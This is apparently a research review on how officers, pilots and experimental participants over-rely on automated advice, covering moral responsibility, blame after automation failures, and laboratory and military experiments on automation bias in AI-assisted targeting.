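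Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in groups. That advice conflicts with what Hutchins saw on navy ships, where crews caught errors because several people handled each bearing. A second reviewer may catch a mistake, but may also make the first reviewer less careful. Neither Cummings nor Hutchins measured which effect is larger.

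Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify three processes that weaken ordinary moral restraint. They take these from Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied atrocities. Under authorisation, people leave the moral question to whoever gave the order. In Renic and Schwarz's version, people of any rank defer to a machine because it seems neutral and superior. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people concentrate on doing each one correctly and have fewer occasions to ask whether anyone should do the work. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human.

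Much of the argument about weapons that choose targets themselves also applies to recommendations, where a person is still involved and may defer to the software. The most relevant case is the American drone programme, which kept humans in charge throughout. An intelligence source said that a hunted man became just a "selector" to the analyst following him. President Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

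Defenders of automated weapons argue that soldiers also kill civilians out of rage and fear, which a program doesn't feel. Renic and Schwarz agree about soldiers, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and well organised. Their history shows that organisations can wear down conscience without machine learning, but not how much a machine's recommendation adds. Obama said he had noticed the change and imposed reforms, so officials can at least try to resist it.

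The philosopher Shannon Vallor has described a slower danger, moral deskilling. In her view, moral judgement is a skill that people gain through practice and lose when machines take away the chance to practise it. An officer learns when a lawful strike is not worth making by facing such cases and living with the results. Schwarz, drawing on Cummings, likewise warns that over-reliance on automation may degrade skills needed for the ethical conduct of war.

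Vallor allows that technology can also build moral skill. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, hopes that handing technical details to machines will leave people more time for questions such as compliance with the laws of war. That is possible if commanders protect the time. Researchers will find it difficult to tell whether moral skill is improving or declining. A simulator can show that a pilot has forgotten how to recover from a stall, but there is no equivalent test of whether a major has become worse at weighing a family's safety against the value of destroying a launcher.

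### Who takes the blame

The moral buffer concerns how responsible operators feel, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines how responsible other people hold them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Both ideas can apply to the same officer, who may feel that the program made the decision but be held responsible for it by an inquiry.

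One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators relied on another reading, which suggested there was plenty. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

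The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. A junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the wings lost lift. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft, monitoring more than flying. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had done so, so under those rules only the humans had failed.

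Elish accepts that these operators made real mistakes and that automation has made flying safer. The official inquiries also found faults in design, training or management, although the American commission wrote that Three Mile Island would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Much of Elish's evidence for misplaced blame comes from news coverage, and two selected accidents cannot show how often blame is misplaced.

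Operators don't always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, investigators had spent months on the cause, and the technicians had had no way of seeing the fault. Elish infers that operators most readily become "crumple zones", absorbing blame for a system they had little control over, just after a well-publicised accident, and that it matters what they could see and do. An officer who approved a disastrous strike would fit this pattern, because their name would be in the log and they would have had the formal power to refuse. But many strikes never become public, and then nobody may take any blame.

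### Telling judgement from a rubber stamp

Bode warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental", and Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (2026) that judgement is becoming procedural. These claims could easily be made about any busy office, so they need a test that a headquarters could pass or fail.

The usual lists of conditions for meaningful control, which Schwarz summarises, include a trained operator, a tested and predictable system, enough information about the target, and a chance to intervene in time. Marijan adds authority and institutional support. Schwarz, following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, also requires that the process behind the decision be the person's own, free of undue influence. An officer could meet every condition on those lists and still approve recommendations without thinking, so an observer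 would also have to watch what officers do.

The time an officer spends on each recommendation is the easiest part of a review to measure. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an officer can complete 32 in an eight-hour shift. If the program sends 200 recommendations in that shift and the officer must answer them all, at least 168 will get less than a proper check, however conscientious the officer is. Speed alone proves little about a single case, since an experienced officer may need only seconds for an easy one, and a long delay may mean only that a lawyer was unavailable. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants, is partly about how long officers spent on each name.

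The observer should find out what information the officer can consult that did not come from the program. If the screen shows only a label, a score and a summary, all produced by the program, the officer can check whether they agree with one another but not whether they are true.

Officers' authority to refuse a machine's recommendation depends on how much trouble refusing causes them. If approval takes one click, but refusal takes a written explanation and a call from a colonel, officers will soon learn which answer their superiors expect. A captain who has refused several times and kept the job is better evidence that officers have this authority than a regulation that permits refusal.

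Actual refusals are the most telling, but counting them can mislead, just as counting agreements can. Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two officers who each refuse 50. The first picks them at random to look diligent, and so stops about 5 of the wrong ones. The second stops 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones. A better measure than the count is

*D* = (share of wrong recommendations refused) − (share of right recommendations refused).

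For the first officer, *D* is 5/100 − 45/900, which is zero. For the second it is 40/100 − 10/900, or about 0.39. Someone who approves everything also scores zero, and a perfect judge scores 1.

To calculate *D*, the observer must know which recommendations were wrong, and in war nobody may ever find out. Müller and colleagues think advice on whether to start a war is impossible to falsify, because the alternative never happens. When software recommends targets, a headquarters could plant recommendations it knows to be wrong, as airports insert false images of weapons to test baggage screeners. It would have to do this in exercises or ensure that no planted recommendation could lead to a strike.

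Requiring an officer to approve the software's targets may do some good even if the officer never refuses one. A general who will be held responsible for every strike has a reason to demand thorough testing before the software enters service. But this works only if the officer has power over the software, which a lieutenant on the night shift does not.

### How far the comparison with a human staff holds

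One reply to all this is that commanders have always depended on work they could not check. Kahn goes further and argues that armed forces never made human control a standard requirement when they delegated tasks to tools. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably, yet the pilot remains responsible. Kahn does not defend empty approval, and agrees that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. But choosing a target differs from a launch, which has one right outcome and lets everyone on deck see within seconds whether the computer achieved it.

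Software that proposes is more closely comparable to a human staff, and the comparison holds in several respects. Slim did not draft most of his own orders, and McChrystal approved targets that he knew only from a briefing. Analysts also discard information, and their commander cannot inspect what they left out. Schwarz cites Suchman's remark that people cannot "see inside each other's heads". Opacity alone is therefore no reason to trust software less than a staff officer.

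Commanders have ways of judging advice from people whose reasoning they cannot see. A commander can ask an analyst how sure she is and notice that she hesitates. Over six months, he can learn that she gives too much weight to radio intercepts. She may also volunteer a doubt that nobody asked about, and concealing one could end her career. Newer programs can also answer questions and give reasons, but the commander has had a lifetime's practice at reading people and very little at reading programs. An update can also change how a program behaves overnight without changing what appears on the screen.

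Copies of one program are likely to share the same errors, whereas analysts in different headquarters tend to make different ones and may catch one another's. Müller and colleagues describe AI taking on work from every level, from the junior staff who spot vehicles in images to the senior analysts who recommend courses of action. An army that handed over all of this work would also lose its way of training new staff, as Hutchins's navy would if a program took the bearings.

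The program is in one respect easier to check than the analyst, because a headquarters can run it on 10,000 past cases with known answers and repeat the test after every update. No analyst could work through that many. If those cases resemble the current situation, the commander may know the program's error rate better than that of anyone on the staff. But a commander who has only the contractor's average error rate knows less about the program's reliability than about that of a lieutenant who arrived last month.

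## Why people over-rely on automated advice: laboratory psychology

Experimenters can decide in advance which of a machine's recommendations will be wrong and then count how many people follow them, which a headquarters at war can rarely do. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and medical staff. They found that people miss problems that a machine does not flag, and follow instructions that their own instruments contradict. Researchers agree less about the cause, which matters because someone who trusts a machine too much needs different help from someone who has no time to check it.

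### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry before the experiments, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case it failed. She argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over in an emergency, the hardest part of the job. An operator who has only watched for months is out of practice, and may make the process swing around its target instead of settling it. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, operators came in up to half an hour early to get that feel.

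Bainbridge cites studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch something that hardly ever changes. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The irony most relevant to military command is that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear what to judge by, since the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

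That is too strong for some military work. An officer who could never search 10,000 images may need only a minute to see that the one the program flagged shows a bus. The half-hour limit also applies less directly to an officer who receives a recommendation every few minutes, although wrong recommendations may still be rare.

The operators Bainbridge describes did not always rely on the machine, either. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which a computer aid made results worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

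### The cockpit experiments

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to measure how people use such aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five studies from this work. In the first, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Skitka told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

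Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Judging by Skitka's averages, the aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The gain outweighs the loss if every event counts equally, but the loss could be far greater than the gain if a few of the twelve are strikes on the wrong house.

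On average, the students guessed that 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94. People can therefore rely on a machine too much even while underrating its accuracy. Students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said this afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through flights that contained similar traps. Making some of them formally accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the performance. In 2000 the same researchers reported that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or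 their overall performance. Accountability can therefore help, but formal requirements may add little to the accountability professionals already feel.

Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Officers who are asked after a bad strike whether they checked the image could likewise give a wrong answer that they sincerely believe.

Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, a point on which Hutchins and Cummings disagreed. Hutchins saw navigation teams catch one another's errors, while Cummings feared that groups dilute responsibility. Forty-eight students flew alone and another 48 flew with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. The co-pilot made no measurable difference to either kind of error. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, which weakens the result as evidence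 against a second reviewer. A second analyst who reviews a file separately, without knowing the first one's answer, is also doing a different job from these co-pilots.

The same experiment varied the training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one had a significant effect. Students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions than those given the usual training (an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

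The remaining studies tested whether people fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and dismiss it. Skitka gave participants written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. When shown both, participants had no general preference for the computer and tended to follow whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had mostly not looked at the contrary evidence.

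People showed a different bias in the scenarios, towards action. When one source recommended shutting down a nuclear reactor and the other recommended leaving it alone, people tended to favour the source that recommended the shutdown, especially when doing nothing might endanger public health. It made little difference whether that source was the computer or the gauges. Targeting software mostly recommends action, and waiting looks dangerous when a launcher is about to drive away. An officer who approves a doubtful strike in those circumstances may be showing a preference for action and little deference to the machine.

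### Attention and the effort of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, used attention to explain the experimental findings. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine is handling to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the habit grows, and the person isn't watching when the machine fails. Sometimes the person looks at the right gauge but doesn't take in what it shows. Both experts and novices make these mistakes, and simple practice does not prevent them.

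Lyell and Coiera's later review of published experiments, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found the bias in people who had only one task, so competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. These people were typically making a diagnosis, and checking the machine's answer was complicated. If complicated checking encourages the bias, an officer would be more likely to accept without proper checking a claim that a man belongs to an armed group than a claim that a shape is a tank. Lyell and Coiera also note that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, meaning people who did the same task without the machine. Without that comparison, some errors counted as automation bias may be ones people would have made anyway.

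Mental workload is often blamed for over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, tested software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software failed to flag and acted on false warnings, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made this worse. Bainbridge quotes an older finding that people let a computer assign work when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is the opposite of what the workload explanation predicts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, accept that workload, stress and time pressure can raise or lower the bias. The effect may depend on whether busy people stop checking the machine's advice or stop using the machine.

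Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault of attitude and so leads organisations to prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, an analyst who does not trust a program too much may still miss an unmarked launcher, because the program's marks on the map have changed where the analyst starts each search.

Attention does not explain every case outside the laboratory either. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as automation bias, since those in charge accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them. Skitka's participants did not discount contrary evidence when they read a page of scenarios, but unlike those in charge at the Post Office, they had no institution to defend.

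### Why better machines get less scrutiny

In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people caught fewer failures when a machine had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Occasional failures give users a reason to keep checking. Lyell and Coiera likewise found that greater accuracy can increase automation bias, because users come to trust the machine and stop examining its output.

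A more accurate program can still be safer even if officers check it less carefully. Suppose a program gets 100 recommendations in every 1,000 wrong and a wary officer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so that 20 get through. A better program gets only 20 wrong, but a relaxed officer catches 30 per cent of them, so that 14 get through. This is a much smaller improvement than the program's makers would expect from the fivefold fall in its own errors. If the officer stopped checking altogether, all 20 errors would get through, as many as with the worse program and the wary officer.

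Trust in one machine can also carry over to another. Kahn and colleagues mention a study in which drivers who first used a more capable driving system went on to trust others that might be less capable. Officers who use good commercial AI every day could similarly come to trust a military program that has had far less testing.

More recent research has looked at AI that explains itself. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without improving their decisions. Both very technical and very simple explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Making people put more effort into checking worked better. Romeo and Conti selected studies about over-reliance, so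 their review is a better guide to what affects the bias than to how common it is. They also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

The bias also occurs with systems more advanced than the simple alarms of the 1990s. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed it when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, discuss it among the risks to human autonomy. They also describe AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may succeed at a difficult task and fail at one that seems simpler. This makes it harder to judge how far to trust a system. An officer can reasonably assume that an analyst who solves hard cases will manage easy ones, but the same assumption about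 a program may be wrong.

### Approving a proposal and vetoing one

Psychologists use "level of automation" to describe how much of a task a machine does. The best-known scale, published by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level five it carries out its proposal if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level ten it acts alone and ignores the person. A system can operate at different levels for different parts of a job. Romeo and Conti divide the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A targeting program could automate the first two almost fully and leave the last to a human.

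Levels five and six correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, respectively. Suppose an operator is redirecting cruise missiles in flight, and a program proposes 100 new targets. Because the missiles are burning fuel, the operator has time to review only 60 proposals, and does so with equal diligence at either level. Five of the 100 are wrong, and they are spread evenly. At level five, the missiles wait for approval, so the 40 unreviewed proposals lapse, and the force loses 38 good strikes and avoids two bad ones. At level six, the missiles strike unless the operator objects, so all 40 strikes go ahead, including the two bad ones.

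The difference may also be psychological. An operator can withhold approval just by hesitating, but a veto means contradicting a decision that appears already made. Cummings argues that people give up responsibility more readily when they see an interface as a legitimate authority, and a countdown to launch could well encourage that view. But pressing an approval button also becomes a habit. An operator who does it several hundred times a day may be no more attentive than one who lets a countdown run. Skitka's students had to press a button to carry out each wrong instruction, and they still did so about two-thirds of the time.

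### What a fall in vigilance costs

The effect of inattention depends on how many recommendations an officer has to review. In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the officer mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of the good ones throughout.

| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong ones approved | Good ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
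| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 5 | about 48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 35 | about 48 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 50 | 475 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 30% | 350 | 475 |

When vigilance falls, the number of wrong recommendations accepted rises from 5 to 35. *D*, the share of wrong recommendations refused minus the share of right ones refused, drops from 0.85 to 0.25. A supervisor who looks only at the overall refusal rate would see it fall from about 9 per cent to about 6, and might attribute that to ordinary weekly variation.

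If the volume of recommendations rises tenfold and reviewers stay equally vigilant, they approve 50 wrong recommendations instead of 5. But their vigilance will probably fall if the headquarters does not add reviewers, since each recommendation then gets a tenth of the time. If the extra volume lowers the catch rate to 30 per cent, wrong approvals rise seventyfold, from 5 to 350, even though the program is no less accurate.

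Per 1,000 recommendations, the inattentive reviewer stops 15 wrong strikes but also about 48 right ones (see the last column). The review is still worth having if a wrong strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a right one is good. Both commanders who disagreed earlier about the truck under the trees would keep this reviewer, since one weighs the harm at four times the gain and the other at nineteen. Someone who cared only about the total number of correct decisions would remove even the attentive reviewer, who stops 45 wrong strikes and about 48 right ones.

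### From students and pilots to combat

None of the percentages from these experiments can be applied to a targeting cell. Skitka's students took part for course credit, in sessions of little more than an hour, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Officers have more training and far more reason to care. They also work with the same program for months, which is long enough to learn its weaknesses but also to stop looking for them. A single session cannot show which effect is stronger.

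Pilots are closer to soldiers in skill and discipline, but a pilot who follows bad advice risks death and usually finds out quickly that the advice was bad. An officer approving a distant strike runs little personal risk from a mistake and may never learn of it.

Fear and exhaustion are harder still to reproduce, and common sense does not reliably predict their effects. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested people who had been awake for more than 20 hours. The tired participants were more careful with the decision aid than when rested, and less prone to automation bias, but they did worse on a second task. A sleepless battle staff may not check its software as carefully, because its second task may be responding to an incoming attack.

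Checking was also unusually easy in the laboratory. In Skitka's flight simulator, the gauge that contradicted the wrong instruction was on the same screen, and the students knew that the gauge was always right. An officer reviewing a target usually has to search for contrary evidence, which may be a blurred image or an account from an informant who could be lying.

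## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public

Since 2022, several research teams have tested how people respond to machine advice in military tasks, and their results appear to contradict one another. People playing drone operators deferred to a robot in most of their disagreements with it, even though its opinions were random. Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore computer labels on a video. Israeli military personnel approved strikes more readily on a human analyst's advice than on a machine's.

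However, some researchers measured how often people changed an answer after hearing advice, others how often they accepted wrong advice, and others whether they preferred a human adviser to a machine. An officer may prefer human analysts, change her mind often when software contradicts her, and still catch most of the software's errors.

### Changing an answer after advice

The largest experiment had 9,000 participants, 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. Each person did five practice rounds and learned after each one whether their answer was right. They then did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most test rounds they then received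 a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate varied with the person's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a short quiz and questions about exposure, programming and everyday use. Allowing for other differences between participants, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their understanding.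 In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to check it.

Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top end of the curve is based on few people. A bigger problem is that Horowitz and Kahn counted every changed answer, so correcting a mistake after seeing the algorithm's recommendation raised the rate as much as abandoning a right answer. The curve may therefore peak at a different point from automation bias. Another of their results is better evidence that experience helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

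The figure of 23 per cent also understates how often people changed their answers when the advice disagreed with them. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted people's first answers about half the time, however good those answers were. Few people change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people changed their answers in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

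*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found more deference in a task that gave people less information to judge by. Participants saw eight grey images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

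In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where a robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67 per cent. These reversals made their judgements less accurate. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of first answers were right, compared with 54 per cent of final answers after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent.

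The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, an animated humanoid changed people's minds in 68 per cent of disagreements, and a machine that gave its verdicts in a plain text box did so in 65 per cent. A targeting program could therefore have this effect without a face or a voice.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, which Holbrook and colleagues think might have led people to infer that it was faulty. But participants had little reason to blame the robot, since they were unsure of their own memories and never learned who had been right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence in their first answers was about 55. It was about 50 among those who then gave way and about 66 among those who held firm. In the online experiment, participants also rated the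 robot as better at the task than themselves. Following the robot made sense given those beliefs, but they were wrong to believe it was competent without any evidence.

Participants were also less likely to reverse a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Skitka's participants leaned towards action in the reactor scenarios, but there acting meant protecting the public. People may therefore lean towards whichever choice seems less likely to hurt anyone.

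Neither of these two experiments included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people were deferring specifically to a machine or would have deferred to any second opinion. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a written dilemma with five options for dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would result in six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would result in four million.

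When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Some cadets wrote that a computer could not understand morality, yet those advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by a human. However, with only 21 cadets in the human group, even a difference of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some people may change their minds simply because someone asks them again.

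### Accepting advice that is wrong

A changed answer is a commission error only if the advice was wrong, so a better test is how people respond to wrong advice. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. They reported that the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public group in 9.0 per cent.

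Those percentages understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted every easier round with advice from an algorithm, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total, and an algorithm gave the advice in about four-ninths of these, or 524. Kahn and colleagues calculate the cadets' percentage from 516 trials. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds, and they use 1,592.

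In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues included only the rounds with wrong advice and controlled for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimated rates were then about twice as high.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
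| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

On either calculation, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. The gap is somewhat more impressive than it looks, because people could make this error only when their first answer was right, and the cadets, who were better at the task, probably gave more right first answers.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The cadets kept their answer in 229 trials where the advice was right. If the advice was right in half of all trials, that is 89 per cent of about 258. It is hard to believe that they rejected good advice so often, and many had probably given the right answer already and so had nothing to change. In practice the cadets were right 77 per cent of the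 time, and at that rate they would have agreed with the algorithm from the start in about 200 of the 229 trials.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer. If the measure also includes people who agreed with the algorithm, the two nearly identical percentages do not show that cadets and the public are equally averse to it. Refusing the advice was also a good policy in this experiment, because a cadet who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft unaided would have identified only 50 per cent by always following advice that was right half the time.

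West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, though they accept that they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets, although the analysis controlled for sex.

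The difference in skill may matter most. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The groups still differed after the analysis allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529, and 236 completed the survey. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

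The cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. The paper gives two figures for how often cadets changed their answers overall, 6.5 and 14 per cent, so the ratio is safer to rely on than either figure. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

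Kahn and colleagues call this justified confidence. But the advisers described as tested were right no more often than the others, because the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random. The cadets adjusted their reliance to a description that happened to be misleading, which they could not have known. An officer who relies on a contractor's account of its own testing is in much the same position. The experiment shows that cadets take claims about reliability into account, but does not show whether they would notice from experience that a claim was false.

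Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested error-catching differently in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024, they showed video clips to 81 trainee officers from all three services. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon from 500 metres away. A stranger approached the team, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed shooting only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent. In half of the clips the stranger had a weapon, and in the rest a camera or a phone.

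Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects on a screen. The labels could be right or wrong. If they influenced trainees' decisions, trainees should have made more correct decisions with right labels than with wrong ones, but Dobos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on them. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

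This is weak evidence that labels have no effect. The 27 trainees who saw the blurred clips made 324 decisions, or about 54 for each type of label in each of the two sets of clips. With so few decisions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that changed one decision in ten. After blurred clips with wrong labels, 45 per cent of trainees said that the labels had affected their decision for the worse, compared with 34 per cent after clear clips with wrong labels, though some may have meant only that a contradictory label was distracting.

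The camera led to far more mistakes than the wrong labels did. It had an unusual shape, and many trainees apparently took it for a weapon. For a stranger in military clothing in a clear clip with wrong labels, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held the camera. In the blurred clips, the chances were 87 per cent with the rifle and 20 per cent with the camera. Trainees therefore usually shot the man with the camera. The same estimates imply that right labels would have made little difference, with about a 35 per cent chance of a correct decision about him in the clear clips and about 16 per cent in the blurred ones.

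Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless describe the trainees as hesitant to fire. They report that in the clear clips, trainees were right 96 per cent of the time when the correct choice was to hold fire. This contradicts the camera result. The figure is probably the percentage of decisions to hold fire that were correct, which was high because trainees seldom held fire when they saw an armed stranger.

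The trainees trusted their own eyes, and were confident even when they were wrong, in the one situation where accurate advice could have prevented many bad shots. Their independence from the machine was therefore no sign of good judgement here. Distrusting these labels was still reasonable, because half of them were wrong. But many trainees said they stopped believing the labels once they noticed the first mistake, and someone who has stopped reading the labels cannot tell useful ones from worthless ones.

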